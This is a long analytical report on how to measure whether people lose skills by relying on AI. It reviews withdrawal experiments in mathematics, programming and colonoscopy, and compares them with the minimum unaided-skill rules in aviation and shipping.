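| | Heavy users, first test | Heavy users, second test | Light users, first test | Light users, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak navigators chose GPS | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
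| GPS weakened its users | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Researchers who ran only the second test would see the same 20-point gap in both cases. They also need the light users for comparison, because everyone's scores might change with age or with practice at the test.

Researchers need to know who chose the tool and why. Even a before-and-after study can mislead if people start using AI more because their skills are already declining, for example during an illness. The strongest protection is to assign the tool at random, which researchers can do in experiments that later take the AI away. Where that is impossible, they should test people's ability before they adopt the AI instead of relying on self-ratings.

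The heavy users in both rows of the table would be equally lost if GPS failed, but the remedy depends on the cause. Someone who never learned to navigate needs teaching, whereas someone who has lost the skill may only need practice.

A test of dependence should measure the ability that matters, without the tool. Measuring wayfinding with GPS switched on is like testing a patient's medical knowledge with the chatbot open. But removing the tool isn't enough if the test measures a different ability. Drawing a map is a different skill from getting home, and listing the foods that are bad for kidney disease is a different skill from noticing that a chatbot has left one out. For AI intermediaries, a better test would give people a realistic question, the sources they would normally have, and enough time to find and check an answer.

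Studies need enough people to detect a small effect. Topete and colleagues calculated that they needed 191 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. Detecting the −0.18 that Miola and colleagues reported would take about 240. With 13 people, and after adjusting for two other factors as Dahmani and Bohbot did, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant. Small studies therefore miss modest effects and tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. Testing many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, so researchers should name their main outcome before they collect the data.

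Long studies also lose participants. Only 26% of Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers returned after three years, partly because the researchers had not planned a follow-up and many of the students had moved away. At that rate, a study that needed 191 people at the end would have to start with more than 700. Researchers studying how chatbots affect people over several years should ask participants at the start to agree to return. They should also run the first tests soon, while they can still find people who have barely used AI.

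## Testing how people perform when AI is unavailable

A withdrawal test takes AI away from people who have been using it, then compares their performance with that of people who never had it. Researchers have run such tests on fractions, school mathematics and programming, and have studied doctors who work with and without AI. In several studies, people who lost AI did worse than those who never had it. In others they did equally well or better. Differences in test design explain much of the disagreement.

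### The steps of a withdrawal test

1. Researchers test everyone without AI. The scores show who already has the skill. They also let researchers screen out people who can't do the task before AI has affected anyone's results.
2. They assign people at random to work with or without AI. If people chose for themselves, those who found the task hardest might choose AI. The group without AI should do the same work with the tools it would normally use.
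3. Both groups work for a set period. Ten minutes may be enough to change how hard people try, but an established skill probably takes months to fade.
4. Researchers remove the AI. Removing it without warning resembles an outage. A warning lets people prepare, so it shows what they can do when they know they will be on their own.
5. Everyone takes a test without AI, on new questions of similar difficulty.
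6. Everyone takes another test weeks later, because a gap may close by then, or may open only once people have had time to forget. Researchers should record how much AI people used in the meantime.

It is hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran four pilot studies before their main experiment on programmers. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens. Without the recordings, undetected AI use in the comparison group would have hidden part of any difference between the groups.

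### Choosing the comparison

Suppose a clinic gives a random half of its kidney patients a chatbot for three months, then tests everyone on diet questions without the chatbot. The chatbot group's average score rises from 50 to 54, and the other group's rises from 50 to 62. The clinic's doctors think a patient needs 60 to manage safely.

Compared with their own past, the chatbot patients improved by four points. Compared with the patients who never had the chatbot, they fell behind by eight:

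$$(54-50)-(62-50)=-8$$

Compared with the doctors' standard, they are six points short.

Only the comparison with the other patients shows the chatbot's effect, because practice or a new leaflet could have changed everyone's score. Comparing scores with the standard shows who needs help, whatever the cause. Regulators also use a standard when they test pilots without automation. Comparing people with their own past performance is the weakest of the three methods, but it may be the only one available where nearly everyone already uses AI.

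### Ten minutes of help with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the simplest one, people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the correct answer. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the last three problems alone.

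Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results after participants lost access to the AI.

| Task | People analyzed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
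| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the simplest experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This test and an attention check removed 25% of the no-AI group and only 3% of the AI group, so the no-AI group lost most of its weakest members while the AI group kept them.

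The researchers fixed this in a larger repeat of the experiment. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to drop. They dropped about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other. They also gave the no-AI group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, and removed it at the same moment as the chatbot so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap shrank to six points, which chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.24$).

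In the same experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers, 27% had used it for hints or explanations, and 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who didn't use the chatbot solved 89%. The no-AI group solved 77%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so these differences may reflect ability rather than the effect of asking for answers. People who were good at fractions probably left the chatbot alone, which would explain why they outscored the no-AI group. The four groups had scored about equally on the pretest, but its three easy problems are a crude measure of ability.

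Liu and colleagues' reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, a US college admission test. The drop in both solving and persistence was clear, although the pretest was a single question. They counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time.

Liu and colleagues warn that if brief use "produces measurable erosion", years of daily use could do profound harm. Their experiments are weak evidence for erosion from brief use, and weaker evidence for harm from years of it. Adults do not forget how to divide fractions in ten minutes, so something else probably explains the gap between the groups. The no-AI group had just practiced on a dozen problems, while many in the AI group had not. People may also have got used to instant answers, as Liu and colleagues suggest, so that working alone felt like more trouble than it was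 worth. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so we don't know whether either effect would wear off within the hour or build up over years.

### Learning something new with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students one of two mathematics chatbots built on GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school took part over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

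KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes a study of students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot, with a protective version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. On practice problems, students with the ordinary version did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the protective version did 127% better. On a later test without chatbots, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the protective version did about as well as those who had never had AI.

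Anyone who judged the chatbots by the practice scores would have wrongly ranked the ordinary version above working alone and wrongly expected the protective version to produce far better mathematicians. The students could not have corrected these mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that those who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about what they had learned.

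Two of the same researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, later worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a three-month experiment, described in Knowledge at Wharton, with more than 200 students in chess clubs. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments in their games, and a random half could also ask for help whenever they liked, including the best move. These students seldom asked at first, but by the end they asked every three or four moves. Their performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the students who got only the automatic tips, and the gap remained weeks after training ended.

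Both groups of chess players improved, but the students with extra help gained less than half as much as they could have. Both groups had AI, so the experiment can't show whether either would have done better without it. It includes a later retest, which is rare. Knowing about the problem may not prevent it, since students told the researchers they knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning.

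Shen and Tamkin's main experiment was about adults learning at work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs using Trio, as fast as they could. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write both programs in full. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

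The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz ($p = 0.010$). Shen and Tamkin give this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. That is worrying, since programmers need this skill when an AI gets something wrong. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer tools that write code without waiting for questions.

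The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into groups by how they had used the assistant. Twelve had relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. The other twelve had asked for explanations or only asked about concepts, and their groups averaged 65% or more. As in the fractions study, people chose their own approach, and each group had only two to seven people. The chatbot experiment in Turkey is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because its researchers chose who got hints and who got answers.

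### Students who did better after using AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 US undergraduates 35 minutes in a supervised room to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and 68% of them did. The others had the web, a library site and a short introductory text, but no AI.

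On a test without AI straight afterwards, the no-AI group scored 56.3% and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Some students cheated on the first test, and AI access made this more common, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a modest part of the gain. The essays AI users wrote without help a week later were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

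The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Most of them asked it to explain concepts. Students who mainly had it draft their essays wrote better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a short presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or without any AI tool. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the other group 68.5%.

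Differences in study time may explain much of the disagreement. Barcaui's ChatGPT group reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the score gap fell from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of ten. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about the same total time learning with or without AI, so any time the chatbot saved went into reading. AI may therefore do the most harm where people can stop as soon as they have something that looks finished, as they can at home.

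Barcaui's experiment also has gaps that a later one could fix. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the no-AI group had stayed away from AI. Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the curves illustrating this assume that both groups knew everything on the first day. Students weren't tested at the end of the two weeks, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or may have learned less in the first place.

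### Experienced doctors

Learning less while using AI is different from losing a skill one already had. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centers used the system on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

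The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

But Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers could then see more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

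One of their own figures points the same way. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived, even though the same device had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier randomized trial. Either the doctors had become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Similar centers that did not adopt AI would have faced the same suspension, so comparing them with the centers that did would have helped settle this.

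A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in doctors only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a trial that appeared in June, was closer to a proper withdrawal test. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimeters.

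| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer growths afterwards and three found more, which is what chance would produce.

The trial can't rule out a modest loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a rate as low as about 23%, which would be a fall, or as high as about 31%, which would be a rise. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final period. Every doctor in the trial used AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much the inexperienced doctors would have improved without it.

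Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still having it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept the skill but been less watchful on days without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees in Poland who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better in their own examinations, but it covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

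### Four reasons for a low score

Someone who performs badly after losing access to AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, may be trying less hard, or may be disoriented by the change. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls losing a skill "deskilling" and never acquiring one "never-skilling". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes using a skill from forming one. The table shows how a researcher could distinguish these four causes.

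| Cause of the low score | What the results look like | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | People did well before they had AI, and still do badly weeks after losing it, even when they try | A pretest, a no-AI group and a late retest |
| Skill never learned | People did badly at the start, and only the no-AI group improved | A pretest and a no-AI group that practices the same task |
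| Less effort | People skip questions or rush, but recover when a right answer earns money | Payment for right answers for a random half |
| Unfamiliar conditions | People do worst just after the AI disappears, and recover after a short warm-up | A warm-up without AI for a random half |

Researchers can combine the last two rows by randomly assigning the people who lose AI to receive payment, a warm-up, both or neither. If payment closes the gap with the no-AI group, the people who lost AI still have the skill. The no-AI group needs the same four treatments, because payment might improve everyone's score.

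None of the studies above included all of these steps. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, so their low scores mean that they learned less. The students in Turkey probably also learned less. Liu and colleagues' participants mostly knew fractions already, so less practice or less effort is the likelier explanation. Paying for right answers would have helped to separate those two. The Polish doctors are the only people here who may have lost a skill they once had, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI made the doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible".

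The remedies also differ. People who have stopped trying may only need to know that the AI is sometimes wrong or unavailable, without any teaching or practice.

### A test for finding and judging information

Most withdrawal tests concern mathematics, programming or clinical skill. Finding trustworthy sources and recognizing wrong claims are different skills, and people may lose them faster or slower. Contractor and Reyes came closest to testing them, because their students had to look things up. People whose chatbot is down can still use a search engine or phone someone, but the second session allowed students no resources, so it tested what they remembered.

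A better test might recruit adults who look up health questions at least once a month and give them ten new questions at the start. Five would form a search test, in which people find the answer and the page it came from. The other five would form a seeded-error test, in which people look for errors planted in printed chatbot answers. In both tests, people could use websites, leaflets and the phone, but not AI.

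For the next three months, a randomly chosen half of the participants would use a chatbot for their health questions and the other half would not. Then everyone would answer ten more questions under the same conditions as at the start, and another ten after a further three months. The researchers would record correct answers, sources, planted mistakes caught, time taken and questions abandoned. Screen recordings during the tests would show whether anyone used AI, as they did in Shen and Tamkin's study.

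Finding people willing to go without AI for three months would be the hardest part. METR's programmers refused to work without it, and the people most attached to their chatbots would probably refuse too. Losing the most dependent participants would make the study underestimate dependence. The researchers could ask everyone to agree to either group before random assignment, and publish how many declined. Paying people to stay would reduce this problem, but nobody should have to give up AI help they need for an urgent illness.

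The study would also have to be large. The gap in Liu and colleagues' better-controlled fraction experiment was 0.19 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, researchers would need about 870 people to finish the study. If 29% dropped out, as in Barcaui's experiment, the researchers would have to start with more than 1,200.

### Using outages as natural experiments

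An outage takes AI away from everyone who uses a service, including people who wouldn't have volunteered for a study. Researchers can't choose when it happens, but users can't either, so it doesn't select people by skill.

Suppose two similar groups of hospital wards check drug interactions with AI systems from different companies, and pharmacists later review every prescription. One company's system fails for a day. On those wards, the share of prescriptions with a missed interaction rises from 4% to 7%. On the other wards, it rises from 5% to 5.5% on the same day, perhaps because the hospital was busy. The estimated effect of the outage is

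$$(7-4)-(5.5-5)=2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The hospital should look at the 7% as well as the 2.5, because a ward that misses an interaction in one prescription in 14 may be unsafe, whatever the cause.

The same method could work for people at home. Researchers would recruit volunteers, record their browsing with their consent, and wait for a chatbot to fail. The log would then show who went to a hospital's website, who switched to another chatbot and who gave up. Researchers could later ask the volunteers about any phone calls they made.

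Few volunteers would happen to need an answer during an outage. If each has one health question a week and is awake for 112 hours of it, about 27 in every 1,000 would have their question during a three-hour outage. The researchers could instead prepare a set of questions and send them to everyone as soon as the service failed. For comparison, they would also need to send similar questions on an ordinary day, and to users of another service during the outage.

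An outage of a few hours mostly shows how people first react to losing AI, and doesn't show whether they would recover with a few days' practice. People can put off a question until the service returns, and those who carry on without it may be the most capable or the most desperate. Services may also fail more often when they are busiest, so researchers should compare the outage with the same hours in other weeks.

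The Polish colonoscopy centers suggest a way around some of these problems. Their AI switched on and off by date, which created a series of planned outages. A hospital could turn its AI off on randomly chosen days, with a pharmacist checking the results to keep patients safe. If it began before staff came to rely on the system, it would also have the early scores that most studies lack.

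## How aviation and shipping set minimum unaided skills

A withdrawal test gives people a score, but someone has to decide which scores are too low. Aviation and shipping regulators have set minimums for a few skills that automation has largely taken over, such as flying by hand and finding a ship's position from the stars. Some of these minimums are law and others are only advice, and the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

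### Why better automation leaves people less prepared

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. But someone who mostly watches gets little practice. The system also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than doing the job on an ordinary day.

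Bainbridge thought this applied to thinking as well as to manual control. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn good strategies by trying them and seeing the results. They get little chance to do either while watching a screen. She also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, so those plants relied on skills that the next generation would not have.

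Operators get less practice at taking control as an automated system improves. An operator who has to take over once a week practices about 50 times a year, while one who has to take over once in ten years may never have done it before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practice in a simulator if that is impossible. Her argument explains why skills should fade but not how quickly, which a regulator needs to know to write a rule.

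### What US law requires of pilots

The table shows three Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules as they stood in July and August 2026. The texts are in *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* and *§ 121.423 Pilots* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations.

| Rule | Who must meet it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| § 61.57(c) | Pilots in command who fly by instruments, for example in cloud | Six instrument approaches, holding procedures, and intercepting and tracking courses, within the previous six calendar months |
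| § 121.439 | Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days |
| § 121.423 | Airline pilots | A set of emergency and hand-flown maneuvers in a simulator every 24 months, and recovery from a bounced landing every 36 months |

Suppose a private pilot flies all six approaches and the other tasks in January. She can fly by instruments until the end of July. From August she can't do so again until she has repeated the tasks, for example in a simulator. If she hasn't repeated them by the end of the following January, she has to pass a proficiency check with an examiner or instructor.

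The best-known rule, § 61.57, exempts airline captains who meet the airlines' own requirements. It counts approaches without explicitly requiring the pilot to fly them by hand. For carrying passengers, however, it counts takeoffs and landings only if the pilot was the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

Airline pilots who miss their three required takeoffs and landings must make three more, supervised by a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest conditions the airline is allowed to use. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and can require more maneuvers before doing so. Pilots who fly regularly meet the original requirement through ordinary work, so the FAA reserves this more demanding test for those who don't.

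The simulator training in § 121.423 comes closest of the three to requiring manual skill. Pilots have to fly slowly, fly an instrument departure and arrival, and keep control after losing reliable airspeed readings, all by hand. They also practice recovering from a full stall, in which the wings lose lift. The rule specifies maneuvers but not hours. According to a copy of a related rule on CustomsMobile, an airline can't substitute a general proficiency check for this training.

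### What the FAA only recommends

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002, 2013) reported that an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines, but did not legally require them, to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low.

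The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017) encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. But it told airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The FAA repeated this in *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), which states that it does not have the force of law.

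The FAA counts landings in its rules but advises against counting hours of hand flying, because it wants captains to decide when to fly by hand based on the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. A pilot two hours short of a monthly quota might choose a stormy night to catch up. Counting landings creates less of this pressure, because every flight ends with a landing anyway and pilots can make up any shortfall in a simulator.

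The FAA also acknowledges that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand in its tests are familiar and repetitive, so they may not measure skill outside those exercises. In the 2022 document, the agency suggests surprising pilots instead, with tasks such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. A copilot carried out their instructions but, unlike a real colleague, didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

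To test control of the aircraft, the researchers had pilots fly with full automation, with partial automation, and without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots which way to steer. Control held up fairly well without those two aids, though only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practiced that way. While arriving at an airport, pilots strayed more than ten knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with full automation and from 7 of 48 without the aids, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

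Pilots sometimes performed worse with partial automation than with less of it. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, pilots steering by hand missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the display's help and 2 of 32 without it. Casner and colleagues concluded that practice with the display switched on probably isn't enough to keep pilots' skills sharp.

Pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were. The researchers took away the flight computer, which follows the route and shows it on a map, and left older radio equipment that every pilot had trained on. Nearly all could still operate it, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant errors.

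The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and switched off the system that normally alerts pilots to them, in effect combining a seeded-error test with a withdrawal test. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Strayed from course or altitude, or came close to stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
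| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still made errors. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked one. With the airspeed fault, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Nearly all of these pilots would have passed a test that recorded only whether they became suspicious.

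Practice didn't clearly help, since pilots who said they at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline pilots may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The FAA has made a similar criticism of its own exercises.

How closely pilots pay attention while the automation is working may matter too. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With 16 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and weaker navigators may simply have been more inclined to daydream. But the result fits the idea that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep more of their skill than those who stop paying attention to it.

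The study has no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no scores from earlier in these pilots' careers, so it shows what they could do in the simulator but doesn't prove that automation had weakened them. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is better evidence of forgetting. Its researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

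Together, the two studies imply that a rule should mainly protect pilots' ability to know where the aircraft is and work out what has gone wrong. According to the FAA, pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing, so the requirement of three takeoffs and landings covers the part of the job that automation has affected least. It probably matters most for pilots on long flights with relief crews, who may seldom get to land. The training with unreliable airspeed readings is much closer to what the studies recommend, although two years between sessions is long for skills that can fade within four months. Airline pilots keep flying and have other regular checks in between, so they are in a better position than the pilots who stopped flying altogether.

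For people who use AI, the nearest equivalents are noticing that an answer conflicts with other evidence and working out which of the two is wrong. Someone may lose much of that ability and still be able to type a search or open a leaflet, just as the pilots could still tune a radio.

### Navigating by the stars

In celestial navigation, a sailor uses a sextant to measure how high the sun or a star is above the horizon, then calculates the ship's position using the exact time and an almanac. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the US Navy's program for training officers at universities stopped teaching it in 2000, and that the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. By then, satellite navigation was far easier and more accurate.

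The Naval Academy brought back celestial navigation in the summer of 2015, as three hours within a broader navigation course. Arneson, writing for the Academy, cited jamming, cyberattacks, and ordinary electrical and satellite failures as reasons. Commander Adan Cruz, the Academy's director of professional development, said that people who can navigate by the stars "can always safely get from point A to point B".

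Three hours is too little time to learn to do that. The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reported that the students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. Some got more practice on summer training cruises or on the sailing team. The Navy's surface warfare school in Newport gave commissioned officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. The Navy had already restored some training in 2011 for the officers who navigate its surface warships.

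The Navy seems to have set both figures by judgment. Neither Arneson nor Ocean Navigator mentions a test of how well officers could find their position before 2006, after it, or after the new lessons. So the case shows that an institution can drop a skill and later regret it, but not how many hours are enough.

An international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, sets minimum skills for merchant ship crews. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, oversees it. IMO's *STCW Code Table A-II/1* (2025) requires officers in charge of a navigational watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more to be able to find the ship's position from celestial bodies. The table is binding on member countries.

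The convention requires the ability, and countries decide how to test it. In one US assessment, described in *NVIC Method*, a candidate has to measure the height of three stars during a single twilight, each to within 2.0 minutes of arc. A 2.0-minute error moves the resulting position line by two nautical miles. Candidates who will work only near the coast don't need to take this assessment.

In another of the assessments, also titled *NVIC Method*, candidates plot their position from three star sightings and may use an electronic almanac and calculation software, so "unaided" here means only without satellites. This makes sense because the method is meant to work when the satellite signal fails. A second satellite receiver would be far more accurate than a sextant, but the same jamming could disable both receivers, just as two chatbots can share the same errors.

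### A minimum under review

Countries are now renegotiating the STCW rules. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) lists more than 400 gaps in the current rules. One entry would delete the references to celestial navigation and sextants. Others would modernize the training, and one groups celestial navigation with Loran and Decca, two older radio navigation systems. Another would have officers learn about the jamming and faking of satellite signals, which is the main reason to keep a method that doesn't use satellites.

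Sub-committee talks in February 2026 left open how much celestial navigation training is still needed, according to *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, a summary by DNV, a company that certifies ships. A UK working group has favored keeping the training. In *Proposal to modernise the Methodology of Teaching, Assessment/ Examination*, the group marked the use of precision instruments as "Keep Essential" and expected students to learn the sextant.

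Countries are unlikely to change the requirement before 2030. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, expects them to adopt the amendments late that year and treats everything agreed so far as provisional (*IMO STCW Review*, 2026). The IMO expects approval in 2029 or 2030 and has not set a date for adoption (*Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*).

### Three forms of minimum

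The minimums in these fields count recent practice, test performance, or specify hours of teaching.

| Form | Example | What meeting it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Six instrument approaches in six months | The person has done the task lately | Whether they did it well, or automation did most of it |
| Tested performance | Three star heights within 2.0 minutes of arc | The person could do the task that day | Unrehearsed problems, and decline since the test |
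| Hours taught | Three hours at the Naval Academy | The person has met the subject | Whether they can do the task at all |

Requiring recent practice has some experimental support, because the 1971 study found that different skills fade at different speeds. Casner and colleagues see the study's influence in current US rules, which let pilots go almost two years without flying before a solo trip in good weather but only six months before flying by instruments. However, a single test after four months can't show that six months is the right limit or that six approaches work better than four, so these numbers are informed judgments.

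Tested performance is the most direct evidence of ability, and regulators rely on it where a lapse would be dangerous. The eCFR's *§ 135.297 Pilot in command* requires captains at charter and commuter airlines to have passed an instrument proficiency check within about the past six months. The quality of this evidence depends on the test, because pilots who know in advance which engine will fail and when can pass by learning the exercise.

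A minimum number of teaching hours is the easiest standard to administer but has the weakest evidence behind it. Naval Academy students and officers at the surface warfare school have both "studied celestial navigation", but probably only one group could find a ship's position with a sextant.

Training requirements also cost money, and regulators may drop those whose benefits they doubt. The US Coast Guard estimates that ending six requirements would save about 825 mariners a year roughly $7,400 each, or about $6.1 million in total (Schuler, 2026, *Coast Guard Proposes Dropping Six Mariner Training Requirements*). It considers the six unnecessary for safety and stricter than the international minimum. Celestial navigation is not among them, but regulators could make the same argument against it if countries remove it from the international STCW rules.

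### Why these fields could set minimums

Pilots and ships' officers have well-defined tasks. An examiner can measure whether a pilot stayed within 300 feet of an assigned altitude, and two examiners will usually agree. Pilots and officers also need licenses, so an authority can stop them from working until they have practiced or passed a test. Airlines and shipping companies share the responsibility. US law, for example, forbids airlines to use a pilot who hasn't met the requirements.

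Regulators also know a good deal about what goes wrong, because aircraft record their flights and investigators examine accidents. The FAA based its 2022 advice on years of such evidence, which it needed to identify the skill to worry about. It reports a pattern of manual flying errors in unusual situations and links them to weak thinking skills.

Little of this applies to everyday information. There is no standard way to find out whether a diet suits someone with kidney disease, and a good answer may depend on the person. Nobody investigates most of the mistakes people make after reading a bad AI answer. A government could hardly ban people from using chatbots because they failed a test on checking sources, and it would be wrong to do so, since those who failed might have no doctor to ask instead.

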